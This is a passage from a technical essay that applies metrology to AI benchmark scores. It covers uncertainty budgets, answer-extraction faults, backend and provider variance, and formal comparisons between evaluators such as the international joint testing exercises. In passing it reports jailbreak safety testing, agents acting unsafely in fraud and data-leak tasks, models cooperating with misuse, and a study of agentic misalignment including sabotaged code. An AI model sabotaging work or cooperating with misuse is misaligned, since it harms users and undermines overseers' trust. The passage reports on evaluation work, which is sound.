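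The measurand determines which score needs correcting. If RedSage-Bench were meant to test whether a model follows formatting instructions, 0.3 per cent might be the correct score. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight benchmarks and found that none is meant to test formatting.

A general allowance for extraction problems wouldn't work either. Extraction rules affected eight of the ten models, but the median gap was only 1.3 points, so an allowance wide enough to cover Primus-Merged would hide every real difference between the others.

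Other faults in the audit were as large:

- RedSage-Bench stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so it was cut off before giving any answer. Removing the limit and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.
- SecEval allows five tokens (word fragments) of output, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3 per cent because the error messages happened to contain some correct answer letters. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4 per cent.
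- On one CTI-Bench task, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and the benchmark leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so the score was 100 per cent. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2 per cent, and under the team's standardised procedure the model scored 70.9.

The Gemma-4 case shows that fixing the arithmetic may not be enough, since neither 100 nor 0.2 is close to the standardised result. These are the worst cases from a search for faults, so they don't indicate the size of a typical error.

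A score below chance is a warning sign that is easy to spot. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 per cent on average, yet Epoch AI recorded 15 per cent for Yi-34B-Chat. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs to get this score, but another 16 would not have fixed the formatting problem.

### Items and repeated runs

More data does reduce the uncertainty from random effects, but the usual formulas can make it look smaller than it is. They assume independent items, and many benchmarks have groups of related ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a formula from the social sciences for such clusters:

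$$u_{\text{clustered}}^2 = u^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\left[\Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2 - \sum_{i \in c} d_i^2\right]$$

Here $u$ is the ordinary standard uncertainty, $n$ is the number of items, and $d_i$ is the score on item $i$ minus the overall average. The square bracket keeps only the products of $d_i$ values for different items in the same cluster $c$, which makes it a covariance term. It grows when a model tends to get all the items in a cluster right or all of them wrong.

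Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard uncertainty rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions provided about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on the reading test RACE-H. The threefold increase on DROP comes from its shared passages, although *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for these calculations, links it to repeated sampling of the same item.

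When an evaluation is run several times, the right method is to average the runs for each item first, then calculate the uncertainty across items. If the earlier 200-item example, with an expected accuracy of 72.5 per cent, is run ten times, treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives an uncertainty of 1.0 point. That is wrong for both possible measurands. The correct uncertainty is 0.6 points for accuracy on those 200 items and 2.7 points for accuracy on the population they came from.

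Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs. Miller advises against this unless zero is the temperature of interest. Consider a hypothetical true/false test on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on those where it was below. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the test cannot reduce it.

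Agents can vary much more from run to run. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran LiveMCPBench 23 times without changing anything. This benchmark gives an agent 95 tasks that require external tools, and a judge model decides whether it completed each one. The scores ran from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 18.9-point range is consistent with that standard deviation, since 23 draws from a normal distribution would typically span about 21 points. The range also tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is the figure to use in an uncertainty budget.

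The agent acts differently in each of these runs, and the judge writes a new list of criteria for each task before grading it, so the same behaviour might pass in one run and fail in another. Vaghasiya and colleagues note that separating these two sources of variation would require grading the same saved transcripts repeatedly, which they did not do.

There may be a third source. If each task succeeded or failed independently of the others, the standard deviation between runs could not exceed √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and it would reach that only if every task were equally hard. A standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is itself uncertain by about 15 per cent, so the observed 5.4 could have arisen by chance from a true value of 4.7. But tasks differ in difficulty. If two-thirds of the variance lies between tasks, roughly as in the 200-item example, independent chance would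 produce a standard deviation of only 2.7 points.

Something probably moves the scores on many tasks up or down together, such as a tool server that is slow for a whole run. An average correlation of 0.03 between tasks is enough to double the uncertainty from 2.7 points to 5.4. An evaluator who ran this benchmark only once and used the formula for independent tasks would miss this effect.

### Choices that repeated runs do not vary

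The *inference backend*, the software that loads a model's weights and generates its output, stays the same from run to run. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five backends and a reference implementation, always taking the model's most likely next token and using twelve random seeds. On GPQA-Diamond, the small model Qwen3 4B scored 35.86 per cent with the reference implementation and 38.89 per cent with the llama.cpp backend. The scores differed by six questions out of 198, even though both were perfectly repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the twelve seeds.

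On GPQA-Diamond, the best and worst backends differed by 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. On the GSM8K maths problems, they differed by less than half a point for three models but by 10.2 and 16.6 points for the other two, both of which scored lowest on the Ollama backend. For one of those two models, Ollama's outputs on GPQA-Diamond were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference outputs, which looks more like a fault in the settings than rounding error. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between backends to both settings and rounding error.

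An uncertainty budget needs a standard deviation rather than a worst case, and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* provides one. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of about a billion parameters on five frameworks and six benchmarks, with four sets of generation settings. With random sampling turned off, the average variance between frameworks was 0.00074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Their table prints 1.7 points, which does not follow from their formula and may be an average of separate standard deviations. The average shift from the baseline never exceeded 1.0 point for Gemma but reached 5.5 for Llama.

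With each framework's default settings, the variance rose to 0.00190, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39 per cent of that variance to the backend. Much of the rest is avoidable. By default, one framework stops after 16 tokens, three stop after 20, and Ollama has no limit. An evaluator who accepts those limits is cutting answers short, and should fix this before drawing up an uncertainty budget.

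Many evaluators pay a provider to run open models for them. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, with four runs each, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed less output than they advertised. In one case, the requested reasoning level never reached the provider, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which matters because evaluators most want to test models soon after release.

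Most of these are faults too. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which was reasonable for a test of providers. For its public results, it normally reruns until no errors remain, so a careful evaluator should see smaller differences.

An agent's score can also depend on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each programming task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between those two extremes.

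The rise had two causes. Up to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks, but the score barely changed (p = 0.40) because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could now install large software packages and run programs that had not fitted in memory before.

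Generous resources make the test easier, and the definition of the measurand should include any resource limit more than three times the recommended one. A lower limit is a modest source of uncertainty. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points to the score.

The effect of prompt wording is harder to estimate. The 6-point range that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss was not clearly distinguishable from the variation between repeated runs of one setup. Berriche and colleagues tested larger changes on one AthenaBench task by comparing prompts with no examples, a few examples, and step-by-step reasoning. Across ten models, the median spread was 7 points and the largest was 40. These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because the scoring software reads only the last line of the output, and a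 model that reasons at length may put its answers elsewhere.

### A budget for one LiveMCPBench score

These figures are enough for a rough uncertainty budget. The budget is for a broad claim about how well this agent would do on tasks like LiveMCPBench's, with any sensible prompt, judge and provider, and moderate computing resources. Several entries come from other benchmarks and models, which the GUM permits as Type B evidence, and two are based on assumptions. All values are standard uncertainties in percentage points.

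| Source | Basis for the figure | Type | One run | Mean of 23 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | 95 tasks; *assumes* two-thirds of the variance is between tasks | A, with an assumption | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Repeated runs, including the judge's randomness | Measured by Vaghasiya and colleagues | A | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Prompt wording | 6-point range from Epoch AI, treated as flat; borrowed | B | 1.7 | 1.7 |
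| Answer extraction, after fixing faults | 1.3-point median gap from Berriche and colleagues, treated as flat; borrowed | B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Choice of judge model | *Assumed* to be within ±3 points | B | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Serving provider | Backend variance from Masoudian and colleagues; borrowed | B | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Computing resources | 2-point range from Anthropic, treated as flat; borrowed | B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
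| **Combined** | | | **7.6** | **5.5** |

With a coverage factor $k$ of 2, a single run that scores 69 per cent gives a result of 69 ± 15, and the mean of 23 runs gives 69 ± 11. The 22 extra runs reduce the uncertainty by less than a third. The choice of tasks is then the largest source of uncertainty, and only writing more tasks can reduce it.

The judge appears in two rows because it affects scores in two ways. Its erratic grading is already included in the 5.4 points, so adding it again would count it twice. Its consistent leniency or strictness is included in the ±3, a guess that needs checking against human graders. The prompt row probably involves some double counting, since part of that 6-point range was ordinary variation between runs. But removing the prompt, extraction and resources rows would lower the one-run total only from 7.6 to 7.4, so refining them would be wasted effort.

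The combined figures also treat the rows as uncorrelated, which is doubtful for prompt and extraction because unusual prompts tend to produce unusual formatting. Even a perfect correlation between those two rows would raise the one-run total only to 7.7. A correlation between runs would have a larger effect. The 1.1 in the last column is valid only if the 23 runs are independent, and runs on the same afternoon may share the same slow server. Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect, and it suggests spreading runs over several days.

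A narrower claim needs a much shorter uncertainty budget. If the definition fixes the tasks, prompt, extraction rule, judge, provider and resources, only the row for repeated runs remains. The standard uncertainty is then 5.4 points for one run and 1.1 points for the mean of 23 runs. This budget is right for a developer checking whether a new version of an agent has improved under the same setup, but it would be misleading in a claim about how well the agent uses tools in general.

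The GUM recommends collecting data when a Type B entry is large. For the provider row, the difference between two providers with $K$ runs at each has a standard uncertainty of 5.4 × √(2/*K*) points, so reducing that uncertainty to 1 point would take about 58 runs at each provider. It is much easier to name the provider and backend in the definition and accept a narrower claim. Collecting data on the judge is more practical, because regrading saved transcripts with a second judge model takes far less compute than running the agent again.

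## Organising a comparison between evaluators

An uncertainty budget covers only the errors its author thought of, so it would not have covered the bug behind Singapore's first GSM8K score. Evaluators can find such errors by measuring the same thing separately and comparing their results. Metrologists have detailed rules for these comparisons, many of which are meant to stop participants from adjusting their results once they know everyone else's.

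### Agreeing on a protocol

The pilot institute drafts the protocol, and CCPR, the international committee for light measurement, requires every participant to agree to it. Under BIPM rules, the protocol lists the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must assess. It need not specify how the laboratories measure, because the purpose is to compare the laboratories' own capabilities.

AI evaluators can't leave as much of the procedure open as metrologists can, since a benchmark score has little meaning apart from its procedure. A sensible protocol fixes whatever defines the measurand, such as the items, the prompt, the number of attempts and the spending limit, and leaves each evaluator to supply its own harness, answer extraction and error handling. If the organiser hands out finished code, the comparison tests little more than whether everyone can run it.

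The protocol should also specify settings where small deviations have little effect on the results, as the hardness group did with its holding times. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that two AI agents working on computer-security tasks gained little from budgets above one million tokens per attempt. With a limit of 2.5 million, slight differences in how two evaluators count tokens would hardly matter.

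The BIPM also wants the protocol to state which of a laboratory's services the comparison can support, or "how far the light shines". A comparison between AI evaluators will often support only a narrow range of evaluations. Good agreement on maths problems is evidence that an evaluator can mark short answers against a key, but it is almost no evidence that the evaluator can test agents or measure how much a model helps with biological weapons.

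### A model as the travelling standard

Before a physical standard travels, the pilot laboratory checks that it is stable and can survive the journey. CCEM's *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (2017), written for electrical measurements, suggest checking this with a small preparatory comparison. The standard then goes from one participant to the next in a loop, or returns to the pilot between visits. The pilot keeps remeasuring it to detect drift, as Salzenstein and colleagues describe.

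An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is in one way a better travelling standard than any metal weight, because its copies are identical, all evaluators can test it at once, and they can use a checksum to confirm that they have the same file. But the model needs a backend to run, and the choice of backend affects scores. The protocol must therefore define the standard as either the parameters alone, which makes the backend part of each evaluator's method, or the parameters together with a specified backend and numerical precision.

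Sending several models is also worthwhile, because a parser may work for one model and fail for another, as the audit by Berriche and colleagues showed. A comparison on one model could easily miss such a failure.

### Checking a hosted model for drift

Most of the strongest models are available only as services hosted on a company's own servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that compression, software bugs or changed settings may degrade the model a provider serves. Overall scores may not reveal the degradation. The guide advises evaluators to run their exploratory items first and check that the results roughly match published scores.

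That check is too weak for a comparison, because the guide's exploratory set has only two to five items. For a model that normally gets 90 per cent right, a score on five items has a standard uncertainty of 13 percentage points, so the check would detect only a gross failure. A single check at the start also can't detect a change halfway through.

The pilot can improve on this by running the same items with the same code at the beginning and end of the comparison, as metrologists do. In the earlier 200-item example with ten runs per item, each score has a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points as a measure of accuracy on those items, and the difference between two scores has a standard uncertainty of 0.8 points. A change of more than about 1.6 points is probably real. With one run per item, the threshold is about 5 points.

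A check for drift may miss small changes, so its uncertainty should be included in the comparison's uncertainty budget. CCPR (2019) calls this the *transfer uncertainty*, and the pilot combines it with each participant's stated uncertainty.

To find out why a score moved, the pilot can run an open-weight model on its own machine alongside the hosted one. If both scores move, the pilot's software is the more likely cause, but if only the hosted model's score moves, the service probably changed. A hosted judge model can drift too. The pilot can detect this by having the judge regrade the transcripts saved from the first round, since those transcripts haven't changed.

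The simplest plan is for everyone to test in the same week, on a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. If the provider changes the model anyway, the BIPM's rule for a broken standard seems right. It allows participants to remove results or abandon the comparison only if they all agree and the failure is clear.

### Submitting results before seeing anyone else's

Laboratories send their results and full uncertainty budgets to the pilot, which keeps the results secret while the participants check one another's work. CCPR prescribes these steps:

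1. Each laboratory confirms that the pilot has recorded its numbers correctly.
2. The pilot circulates all the uncertainty budgets without the results. Participants can query a budget that looks too small, and the pilot forwards the questions anonymously. A laboratory may revise its budget, but only to make its total uncertainty larger.
3. The pilot circulates *relative data*, which show whether each laboratory's measurements are consistent with one another but hide how they compare with the pilot's.
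4. After the participants have discussed any obvious outliers without naming laboratories, the pilot issues a first full report, Draft A, with names and values. From then on, no laboratory can correct its results. If it finds a mistake, the pilot records the correction in an appendix.

Relative data would be easy to produce for AI. CCPR uses ratios, but differences suit percentages better. Suppose an evaluator and the pilot have both tested three models:

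| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score minus pilot's score | −6 | −6 | +1 |
| Relative data (the same, minus the row's average) | −2.3 | −2.3 | +4.7 |

The pilot shows the evaluator only the bottom row. From this the evaluator learns that something about Model C is out of line with the other two and can look for a fault, but not whether its scores for all three models are generally too high or too low. The method cannot detect an error that affects every model equally, so a parser that lowered every model's score by six points would not change the bottom row.

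If a result looks anomalous, the BIPM has the pilot ask the laboratory to check for numerical errors without telling it the size or direction of the anomaly. If the laboratory finds none, the result stands. A laboratory can't withdraw a poor result unless the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a damaged standard. If it thinks the result is unrepresentative, it can ask for a new comparison with one other institute, which counts as a separate exercise.

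### Why evaluators who share code are not independent

Agreement is good evidence only if the participants could have made different mistakes. Suppose each of $N$ evaluators has an uncertainty $u_{\text{own}}$ from its own work, and all of them share one further source of error. The uncertainty of their average is

$$u^2(\bar{x}) = u_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{u_{\text{own}}^2}{N}$$

Let $u_{\text{own}}$ be 1 point and $u_{\text{shared}}$ be 2 points, perhaps because all the evaluators use the same judge model, which may be too lenient. Three evaluators would get results about a point apart. Anyone who treated those results as independent would give their average an uncertainty of 0.6 points, but the correct figure is 2.1. With thirty evaluators, the correct figure would still be 2.0, and nobody could detect the shared error from the scores alone.

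Seah and colleagues found an error in Intercode, a set of hacking exercises. The prompt for one task told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Many institutes could have run this task and agreed on a score that was too low.

The International Network's guide recommends common frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce one-off programming errors. That is good advice for an evaluator working alone, but in a comparison a fault in the framework affects everyone who uses it. I would not have every participant write new software, but at least one should build its harness from the written protocol alone, and at least one should use a different judge.

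CCPR asks laboratories to separate the effects common to all their measurements from those that vary between measurements. Evaluators similarly need a list of any code, prompts, judge models and providers that two or more participants share.

Public debate is usually about a different kind of independence, that of evaluators from developers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. An evaluator with no ties to any developer may still share its errors with every other evaluator.

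### The international network's joint exercises

The network has run three joint exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and Seah and colleagues describe the third, which had two strands. The same nine members took part in both exercises: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

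| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and MMMLU, a test in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; only the US ran MMMLU |
| Safety in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
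| Agents: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore |
| Agents: cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | 40 Cybench and 79 Intercode tasks | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

The 2024 exercise is the only one with published scores from several institutes for the same model and benchmark side by side. These are the GSM8K results, in per cent, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute:

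| Institute | First score | After joint debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | No change reported |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | No change reported |

The joint debugging traced the gap to output parsing and token limits, and it was a sensible way to learn from a first attempt. But the exercise had serious flaws as a formal comparison. The experts met every week during testing, so nobody's results were sealed. Singapore reported no uncertainty for its score, and BIPM rules would have kept that score out of the draft report.

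The correction is the most important difference. Singapore's 96.2 is probably the better estimate of the model's accuracy, but 89.9 is better evidence about Singapore's evaluation process at the time, because Singapore would have got that score if it had tested alone. The institutes published both numbers, but a key comparison would keep 89.9 as the official result unless Singapore found the error before Draft A.

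Debugging after a disagreement also tends to favour agreement, because people look hardest at the score that stands out and stop when it matches the others. After the correction, the Singapore and US scores differed by only 0.2 points, and the UK score was at least 1.4 points lower. Singapore and the US had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts and the UK had not, so the shared examples may explain some of their agreement.

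*Preregistration*, which means documenting and approving the plan before testing begins, would help here. The three institutes discussed it after their tests. It could have settled in advance which score counted, who would review the transcripts and what would justify a correction, though it would not have fixed the parser. Ideally, the plan would have every participant check a random sample of transcripts, including those whose scores agree.

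Vij and colleagues describe a much larger effort, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts, but one laboratory did most of the measuring. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and the other institutes judged the responses in the languages they knew. On average, human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

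This design can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the people who judged it. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright infringement, but the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The reruns by Japan and Australia came closer to a comparison between evaluators, since they used the same prompts and settings with slightly different inference environments. The main results came from a single run per language, after repeat runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent enough.

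The fraud and data-leak strand had the same basic design, except that annotators no longer saw the judge models' verdicts next to the responses they were marking, which made their labels more independent. Agents behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks with one model and 23 per cent with the other. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English annotations, which tested the marking but not the software that produced the responses.

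The cybersecurity strand was the best opportunity for a proper comparison. Three institutes tested the same open models on the same tasks, with a common baseline of ten attempts per task. But they divided the variations in temperature, prompts, tools and token limits among themselves, and the main analysis combined the runs. The best-fitting statistical model included terms for all those settings but not for the institute. If one institute's set-up had lowered its scores, the drop could have appeared as an effect of whatever setting that institute was varying.

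Most settings made little difference. Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and hardly affected Model F's, although the report's summary of key findings swaps the two models. A keyword search found signs of virtual machine faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's, which is a good reason to check the test environment before computing a degree of equivalence.

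### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety evaluations on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those for four of its own models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the exercise as simultaneous assessments. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

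In metrological terms, Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged standards but measured different quantities. Each used its own tests, so they had no shared score to compare. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI says its internal tests had also shown its reasoning models to be strong. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only a general pattern.

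OpenAI said it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and some of its tests show why. In one, OpenAI took conversations that people had found by trying to make its own models break their instructions, and replayed them to Claude. Claude's good result is partly to be expected, because the attacks were designed for other models. Another test asked models to protect a password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000, so it could not detect a difference between models or evaluators.

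The exercise was still useful because each company tried scenarios the other had not thought of. To make it a comparison of evaluators, both companies would need to run at least one common test on the same models and seal their results. This looks feasible, since OpenAI found the evaluations fairly easy to run and thought standard scaffolding would make them easier.

There does not seem to have been a second exchange of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations jointly study failures such as sabotaged code. But a joint study by one team produces one set of results, even when its members come from different organisations.

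### What the July 2026 guide adds

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the best-practice guide that the network completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide supplies much of what a comparison protocol would need. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. It also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, so that two evaluators can tell whether they ran the same one.

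The guide is for third parties running existing automated tests, mainly of capability, and does not explain how to compare evaluators. It also leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, models' behavioural tendencies and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover most of what the second and third joint exercises measured. UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

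The advice to investigate large differences from developers' published scores helps evaluators catch problems such as a broken server. But an evaluator that keeps debugging until its score matches the developer's has turned the developer's score into the reference value, and its own result is no longer an independent check. One remedy is for the evaluator to record its own score before looking up the developer's, and to report both that first score and any later correction.

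### Comparing evaluators when the items are secret

The tests that matter most for safety are often the hardest to share. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers or let test items into training data, which would spoil the test.

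Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private and publishes results for each model. In November 2026 it listed a 1.4 per cent chance that a chemical misuse attack would succeed in one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7 per cent chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Outsiders can't rerun the test, look for faulty items or check whether another evaluator means the same thing by "chemical misuse". Each figure comes from one laboratory, so nobody can tell from the figures how large the dark uncertainty is.

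Evaluators could still hold a comparison while keeping the test items secret from the public. Key comparisons are already partly confidential, since only the participants see Draft A. A few vetted evaluators could bring their harnesses to one secure site, run the same hidden items and publish the protocol, their uncertainty budgets and their differences from the reference value. Publishing a checksum of the item set beforehand would let participants verify later that nobody had changed the items. If the model is hosted, the items also pass through its provider's servers, so the provider would need to agree not to keep them.

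Such a group would be small, and its members might share blind spots. They could bring in more evaluators by adding a harmless public set, such as ordinary chemistry questions in the same format. That would test the harnesses, but not how evaluators handle refusals or decide whether a partial answer is dangerous, which are likely to be the most consequential areas of disagreement.

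## Testing agreement and handling outlying results

Once the evaluators have submitted their scores, the pilot checks whether the scores agree. They will almost never be identical, so the test is whether they differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. If they do, somebody has to decide how to handle the outlying scores.

### Measures of agreement

Metrologists usually start with the *weighted mean*, which gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. For $N$ results $x_i$ with standard uncertainties $u_i$, each result has the weight $w_i = 1/u_i^2$, and

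$$\bar{x} = \frac{w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_N x_N}{w_1 + \dots + w_N} \qquad\qquad u^2(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{w_1 + \dots + w_N}$$

*Cochran's Q*, also called the observed chi-squared, adds up the squared distances from that mean, each measured in units of the result's own uncertainty:

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{u_i^2}$$

If the results are independent, their errors are roughly normal and the stated uncertainties are right, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom and averages $N-1$. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), guidance from the international committee for chemical measurement, gives an example with six simulated measurements of lead, in which Q is 1.5. This is well below the expected 5, so the results look consistent.

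CCQM uses Q as a guide to whether results agree. If Q is below $N-1$, it is normally safe to assume that they do. If Q is above the value that consistent results would exceed only 5 per cent of the time, the results look inconsistent. If Q is between these two values, the committee has to use its judgement.

The *Birge ratio*, $\sqrt{Q/(N-1)}$, is the factor by which every stated uncertainty would have to be multiplied for $Q$ to equal its expected value. A ratio near 1 suggests that the stated uncertainties are about right.

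Q and the Birge ratio describe the whole set. To find out which result is out of line, metrologists use the *normalized residual*:

$$r_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{u_i^2 - u^2(\bar{x})}}$$

The subtraction under the root is needed because each result pulls the mean towards itself. Many people divide by $u_i$ alone. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, found that this made little difference with 16 results, but it can matter with three. Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, classify a result as discrepant if its residual is beyond ±2.

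### The GSM8K scores before and after debugging

The Singapore AI Safety Institute reported no uncertainty for its GSM8K scores, but the binomial formula with 1,319 questions gives 0.83 points for the first score and 0.53 for the corrected one. The table uses the same formula for the other two institutes, and the results match their reported figures almost exactly.

| | First score | *u* | Residual | After debugging | *u* | Residual |
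|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 0.83 | −6.4 | 96.2 | 0.53 | +0.7 |
| UK | 94.8 | 0.61 | +0.3 | 94.8 | 0.61 | −2.1 |
| US | 96.4 | 0.51 | +4.7 | 96.4 | 0.51 | +1.2 |
| Weighted mean | 94.7 | 0.36 | | 95.9 | 0.31 | |
| **Q** (2 degrees of freedom) | **44.5** | | | **4.5** | | |
| **Birge ratio** | **4.7** | | | **1.5** | | |

With 2 degrees of freedom, consistent results would exceed a Q of 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. They would reach 44.5 only about 2 times in 10 billion, so the first scores clearly disagree. After the institutes fixed the answer parsing and token limits, Q fell to 4.5, which consistent results would exceed about 10 per cent of the time.

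The residuals are harder to interpret. Before the debugging, the American score looked discrepant too, although nobody ever found anything wrong with it. With only three results, one faulty score can easily shift the mean enough to make a sound one look discrepant, and Singapore's low score had pulled the mean down, away from the American one.

After the debugging, the British score has a residual of −2.1, even though the set passes the Q test. Dividing by $u_i$ alone would have given −1.8, which is within ±2. The residual of −2.1 is weak evidence of a problem, because when three consistent results have equal uncertainties, at least one residual falls beyond ±2 about 11 per cent of the time.

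The probability that at least one consistent result has a residual beyond ±2 grows with the number of participants. Merkatas and colleagues calculate that this probability is 53 per cent for 16 results. Each result has a 95.45 per cent chance of staying within ±2, and 0.9545 to the sixteenth power is 0.47. A pilot laboratory that treated every residual beyond ±2 as an error would wrongly flag at least one laboratory in more than half of such comparisons.

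### What Q can miss with few evaluators

A Q of 4.5 is in CCQM's middle zone, between 2 and 5.99. It would be a mistake to read it as proof of agreement, because Q has little power to detect disagreement among three evaluators. Suppose they all have the same stated uncertainty $u$, and dark uncertainty adds an extra spread with standard deviation $\tau$. The chance that Q exceeds 5.99 is then

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{-3.0}{1 + \tau^2/u^2}\right)$$

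When the extra spread equals the stated uncertainty $u$, Q detects it only 22 per cent of the time. The extra spread must be about 3.5 times $u$ for the chance of detection to reach 80 per cent. With 16 evaluators, the chance of detecting an extra spread equal to $u$ would rise to about 64 per cent, so Q would still miss it more than a third of the time.

The Birge ratio is just as uncertain. For their 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, Merkatas and colleagues used maximum likelihood to estimate an inflation factor of 3.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 to 4.6. An evaluator with only three scores can infer very little from a ratio of 1.5.

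For results in the middle zone, CCQM recommends looking at the participants' record. Agreement in at least three earlier comparisons on closely similar materials supports treating the results as consistent. New materials, or new methods at many of the laboratories, make hidden disagreement more likely. The three institutes had never done a joint comparison before, and the kind of exercise was new, so CCQM would advise against assuming that their uncertainties account for all the variation in their results.

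### Why shared questions make Q too small

The calculation has a more serious problem. Bich and colleagues require each participant's measurement to be independent of the others, but all three institutes used the same 1,319 questions. The choice of questions therefore cannot explain a gap between their scores, yet it contributes to each stated uncertainty. CCQM mentions the same difficulty in chemistry, where laboratories may all calibrate their instruments with the same substance.

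Suppose a share $s$ of each institute's variance comes from the choice of questions. Only the remaining $1-s$ can make the scores differ, so the correct statistic is

$$Q_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{Q}{1-s}$$

The corrected GSM8K scores fail the 5 per cent test when $s$ exceeds a quarter. In the earlier 200-item example, roughly two-thirds of the variance lay between items. That value of $s$ would raise Q from 4.5 to 13.5, which consistent results would exceed only about 0.1 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, runs hardly vary, so $s$ is close to 1 and almost any gap has to come from a difference in procedure.

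So the three institutes probably still disagreed after the debugging. The UK's different worked examples are one candidate explanation.

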